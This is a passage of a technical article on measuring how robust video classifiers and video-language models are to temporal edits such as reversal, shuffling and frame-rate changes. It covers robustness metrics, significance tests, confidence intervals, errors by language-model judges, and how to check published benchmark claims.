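| Absolute robustness | 1 − 6/100 | 0.94 |
| Relative robustness | 1 − 6/70 | 0.914 |
| Resist rate | 240/280 | 0.857 |
| Answers that changed correctness | 40 + 16 | 56 |

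If the edit had made the original answers wrong and all the questions were order-sensitive, the model's temporal sensitivity score would be 40/280, or 14.3%. Calculating the flip rate also requires a record of which wrong answers the model chose.

Relative robustness is higher than the resist rate because the 16 new right answers offset some of the 40 losses. You can't tell from accuracy alone how many answers changed. For example, these three models all start with 280 right answers and end with 256.

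| Model | Stay right | Become wrong | Become right | Relative robustness | Resist rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 24 | 0 | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| B (the example) | 240 | 40 | 16 | 0.914 | 0.857 |
| C | 180 | 100 | 76 | 0.914 | 0.643 |

Model C's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 176 questions, which would matter to anyone relying on individual answers. This count can understate how many answers changed, because it leaves out switches from one wrong option to another.

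### What the classifier benchmarks found

Yi and colleagues tested on half the classes in each of two datasets, Kinetics and Something-Something. They counted six of their 12 kinds of damage as temporal: motion blur, two forms of compression, bit errors, packet loss and a changed frame rate. None of these deliberately reorders the frames. Changing the frame rate lowered the eight classifiers' scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points on Kinetics and by 3.4 to 11.9 points on Something-Something, whose labels depend more on movement.

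TimeSformer, the only transformer among the eight models, had the highest mPC on both datasets. The rest of the Something-Something ranking is less certain, because the published mPC for six of the models is 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than the average of the 12 scores printed beside it. Recalculating the averages moves a classifier called TAM from fifth place to third.

Schiappa and colleagues tested six classifiers, including TimeSformer, on 18 kinds of edit at five severities. Five of the edits were temporal. The table gives relative robustness from their supplementary material, averaged over severities.

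| Edit | Kinetics, six models | Something-Something, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Different sampling rate | 0.92–0.96 | 0.60–0.98 |
| Reversal | 0.92–0.96 | 0.22–0.46 |
| Frames shuffled within segments | 0.89–0.97 | 0.56–0.98 |
| Segments shuffled | 0.94–0.99 | 0.40–0.77 |
| Freezing | 0.95–0.99 | 0.43–0.76 |

The models were also robust to temporal edits on two smaller datasets, UCF101 and HMDB51. The researchers conclude that Something-Something requires temporal information because many of its actions become different actions when reversed.

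The low reversal scores therefore may not be failures. If all actions were equally common, a perfect classifier would give the original label to only about 20% of reversed clips, based on Price and Damen's count of actions that keep their label when reversed. Its relative robustness would be 0.20. The three convolutional networks scored 0.22 to 0.26, and TimeSformer scored 0.46.

The paper treats TimeSformer's higher scores on temporal edits as a sign of robustness, but on reversed clips they could mean that the model often failed to detect the change of direction. However, its internal representations separated opposite actions better than those of the other models. Scoring reversed clips against the label of the opposite action, where one exists, would show which explanation is right.

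#### Training on perturbed clips

Training a classifier on damaged clips had mixed results. Yi and colleagues trained 12 copies of a small network, each on a different kind of damage. Most copies did best on the damage they had trained on, but nine of the 12 had a lower mPC than the copy trained on clean clips, and ten were less accurate on clean clips. Some gains transferred between similar faults. For example, training on packet loss raised accuracy on clips with bit errors from 67.3% to 71.7%.

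Schiappa and colleagues retrained models on shuffled, frozen and resampled clips, then tested them on UCF101-DS, a set of real videos with unusual lighting, viewpoints, actors and other features. By their published formula, the training raised the accuracy of ResNet50, a convolutional network, by about 14%, but lowered that of X3D, another convolutional network, by about 9% and that of MViT, a transformer, by about 44%. A tester therefore can't assume such training will help on real footage, even for convolutional networks.

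#### Video-text retrieval

In *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022), Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues applied similar tests to retrieval, in which a model matches videos with written descriptions. They used the same two formulas but replaced accuracy with recall, the share of searches that return the right video near the top. On MSRVTT, a set of short clips, relative robustness to temporal edits ranged from 0.88 to 1.03.

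No model was robust when the researchers shuffled segments of the long cooking videos in YouCook2. The paper calls this good behaviour. The test matches each description with a particular stretch of a video, so after the shuffle that stretch probably shows a different step.

*Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two models, CLIP4Clip and X-Pool, find the right description for a video after each of 12 kinds of edit. On MSRVTT, at the highest severity, cutting and reordering chunks of video did the least harm. The right description came first for 32.8% of the videos with CLIP4Clip and 33.6% with X-Pool, compared with averages of 17.0% and 20.0% over all 12 edits. On ActivityNet, which has longer videos and descriptions, compression did less harm than reordering. These models may depend little on order, but the descriptions may also be easy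 to match without it.

### Is the drop larger than chance would produce?

In the worked example, accuracy falls by six points. McNemar's test estimates how easily that could happen by chance, using only the 56 questions whose correctness changed. If the edit had no effect on accuracy, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so the tester would expect about 28 of each. The test measures how far the real counts are from an even split:

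(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (40 − 16)² / 56 = 10.3

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 10.3 or more about 0.1% of the time, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If fewer than about 25 answers change, an exact binomial test is safer than this approximation.

The tester should also report how large the drop might be. With *L* losses, *G* gains and *N* questions, the standard error of the drop is

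√[L + G − (L − G)²/N] / N = √(56 − 1.44) / 400 = 1.85 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives an interval of 2.4 to 9.6 points for the drop. For the resist rate of 85.7%, the interval is about 81% to 89%.

A reader who has only the two accuracies, 70% and 64%, can't do this paired calculation. They could treat the accuracies as results from two separate sets of 400 questions, but the interval for the drop would then run from −0.5 to 12.5 points, which includes zero. Comparing results question by question removes the variation in difficulty between questions, so it can detect smaller effects. Publishing the four counts in the first table would let any reader run the paired test.

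Testing many edits makes false alarms more likely. If 20 edits have no effect and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 5% threshold. The tester can choose the main comparison in advance or divide the threshold by the number of edits. With 20 edits, the threshold becomes 0.25%, which the worked example still passes.

### Guessing and option order

In the example, guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin above chance falls from 45 points to 39. It keeps 87% of that margin, compared with 91% of its accuracy. Correcting for chance matters more for weak models. A model that falls from 30% to 25% has lost its whole margin, yet its relative robustness is 0.83 and its absolute robustness is 0.95.

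Guessing also lowers the resist rate, even if the edit does no harm. Suppose a model reliably answers 240 of the 400 questions correctly and guesses on the other 160, getting 40 of those right by luck, for 280 correct answers in total. If the edit doesn't affect the 240 reliable answers but makes the model guess again on the rest, about 30 of the 40 lucky guesses become wrong and about 30 of the 120 wrong guesses become right. Accuracy stays at 70%, but the resist rate is only 89%. McNemar's test avoids this problem because it compares losses with gains, which are about equal here.

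A preference for one option has the opposite effect, because it keeps the answer the same if the options stay in place. TemRobBench's repeat test exposes this preference on reordered videos. A tester can apply the same three-out-of-four rule to the clean videos, putting the right option in each position once. The four option orders still count as one question in the statistics.

### Repeated runs and related questions

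If a second clean run turns eight right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right, the model's resist rate with no edit is 272/280, or 97.1%. The tester should compare the 85.7% in the example with this figure instead of 100%. The tester should also repeat tests that use random edits, such as by trying several shuffles, to see how much the result depends on a particular one.

The calculations so far also assume that the questions are independent. If four questions concern the same video and the edit hides an important moment, the model may get all four wrong for the same reason. For *m* questions per video, the variance of the drop grows by roughly the factor

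1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between changes in correctness on questions about the same video. If ρ is 0.3, the six-point drop has these intervals.

| Videos | Questions per video | Variance factor | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 to 9.6 points |
| 100 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 11.0 points |
| 40 | 10 | 3.7 | −1.0 to 13.0 points |

The tester can estimate the interval without knowing ρ by bootstrapping over videos. Each repetition randomly draws as many whole videos as the original set contains, with replacement, keeps all the questions for each video, and recalculates the drop. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these drops gives the interval.

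Existing datasets can contain many clips from the same video, which aren't independent. UCF101-DS has 4,708 clips from only 536 videos, an average of about nine per video. One video of a haircut supplied 76 clips, of which MViT labelled 32 correctly and ResNet50 labelled 18. Schiappa and colleagues point out that models give different results for clips from the same video, but those clips still share a setting, a camera and a person.

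### Answers marked by a language model

If a model answers in its own words, testers often use another language model to judge the answers, and the judge makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones. True accuracies of 70% and 64% are then measured as 68.0% and 62.6%, so a six-point drop is measured as 5.4 points.

The judge's mistakes distort the resist rate more. Even if no answer in the example changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the judge would accept 272 answers on clean video and only about 253 of those again after the edit, for a resist rate of 93%. This assumes that the judge's mistakes in the two runs are independent. If the model gives the same answer in the same words both times, the judge will probably repeat any mistake, and the effect will be smaller.

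A judge that grades answers about clean and edited clips differently is a bigger problem than one that makes the same errors on both. If a model mentions that the edited video flickers and then answers correctly, the judge may mark the extra comment as an error and create a drop that isn't real. To check for this, people can grade a random sample of answers without knowing which version each came from, and the tester can report the judge's error rates separately for clean and edited clips. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the problem.

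The judge's verdicts are also best reported separately from other scores. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2025) used the language model DeepSeek to decide whether descriptions of aerial videos matched the reference captions. DeepSeek accepted 85.5% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's descriptions and 59.0% of LLaVA-Video-72B's. The researchers then averaged these figures with four measures of similarity in wording, and LLaVA-Video came out ahead, 26.1 to 21.9.

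### What 200 videos can't establish

The same benchmark includes the test described earlier, with dropped or shuffled frames in 200 MVBench videos. Most changes in accuracy were smaller than ShareGPT4Video-8B's 3.2-point gain. Accuracy didn't change for the Gemini 1.5 models, fell by 0.2 points for Video-ChatGPT-7B and 0.8 points for VideoLLaMA3-7B, and rose by 1.65 points for the Oryx models. Wang and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

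With 200 questions, the margin of error is much larger than most of these changes. It depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong, which the paper doesn't report.

| Share of answers that change correctness | 95% margin with 200 questions | Questions needed to detect a one-point drop 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±3.1 points | About 3,900 |
| 10% | ±4.4 points | About 7,800 |
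| 20% | ±6.2 points | About 15,700 |

ShareGPT4Video gained about six correct answers overall. If 20 answers changed, 13 from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, McNemar's statistic would be 1.8, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The result is compatible with no effect, as is every smaller change in the list.

A measured change of zero doesn't establish robustness either. With a margin of 4.4 points, Gemini's true accuracy could have fallen by four points. To claim robustness, a tester should decide in advance how large a drop is acceptable, such as two points, and then show that the whole interval stays within that limit. Two hundred questions are usually too few for this.

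There are other reasons to doubt the published numbers. If each of the 200 videos has one question, each answer is worth half a percentage point, so a single pair of runs couldn't produce a change of 0.2 or 0.8 points. Some answers may be missing, or the figures may be averages. Oryx-34B also ranks first of 23 models for temporal robustness, but the discussion describes it as a larger model that struggles.

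It is also unclear whether the test's 0.2 probability of dropping or shuffling applies to each frame or to each video. If it applies to each video, about 160 of the 200 clips were unaltered, and any effect would appear about a fifth of its true size. A separate noise test in the paper suggests that it applies to frames. Adding noise with a probability of 0.3 lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by 41.9 points, which would be almost impossible if only about 30% of the videos had noise.

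### Why one average hides opposite goals

A model should keep its right answers in a stability test but change them in a sensitivity test. Suppose two models each keep 95% of their right answers under flicker. On reversed clips whose right answer has changed, the first keeps 95% of its original answers and the second keeps 10%. A benchmark that counts every kept answer as a success would give the first model an average of 95% and the second 52.5%, although the second is clearly better at following the video.

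Schiappa and colleagues' overall scores for Something-Something can't show which model a user should prefer, because they include edits for which a higher score isn't always better. X3D and TimeSformer have almost the same average relative robustness, 0.76 and 0.77. X3D scored higher on noise (0.67 against 0.59), where a higher score is plainly better. TimeSformer scored higher on temporal edits (0.78 against 0.61), but that category includes both freezing, which usually leaves the label right, and reversal, which usually doesn't.

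INFACT's average showed that rewarding changed answers on the reversed clips before averaging doesn't solve the problem either. The tester should report stability and sensitivity separately, with one result for each edit. If a product needs a single pass mark, a minimum for each measure is safer than a minimum for their average.

### Judging a published claim

A reader can check a published robustness claim in five steps. The order matters because precise statistics are of little use if the edit never reached the model.

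| Step | What to look for | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the edit sampled? | Sampling rule, length of the edit, saved frames | The model may have received the clean video |
| 2. Was the answer still valid? | A human check, or a new answer derived from the edit | A high score may be a failure |
| 3. Which controls did the testers run? | Re-encoded clean clips, text alone, matched frame counts, repeated clean runs | Something other than the edit may explain the result |
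| 4. How large is the uncertainty? | Losses and gains, intervals, number of separate videos | Small differences and rankings may be noise |
| 5. Which models did they test? | Exact versions, dates and settings | The result may not apply to the model in use |

Some of the robustness to temporal edits that Schiappa and colleagues report for classifiers on Kinetics may come from sparse frame sampling. The paper apparently lists the interval between the frames each model received. TimeSformer took one frame in every 32, so shuffling frames within segments of up to 32 would hardly change the order of its input. The three models that took at least one frame in every five scored 0.89 to 0.91 on this edit, and the three with longer intervals scored 0.95 to 0.97. Sparse sampling can't be the whole explanation, because TimeSformer and I3D are both listed with eight frames but scored 0.98 and 0.56 on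 Something-Something.

The original label probably remains valid for most Kinetics clips, since a reversed clip of someone playing a guitar still shows someone playing a guitar. The most useful extra control would be to repeat one frame throughout the clip. If accuracy barely fell, the models could recognise most of the actions from appearance alone, and their stability would be little evidence of how they handle time.

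The benchmark has nearly 18,000 Kinetics clips per condition, so sampling error is small. If 5% of answers switch between right and wrong, the margin of error is about 0.3 points. The main limitation is that all six models are action classifiers, the newest from 2021, so the result is very weak evidence about how a current video LLM would handle the same edits.
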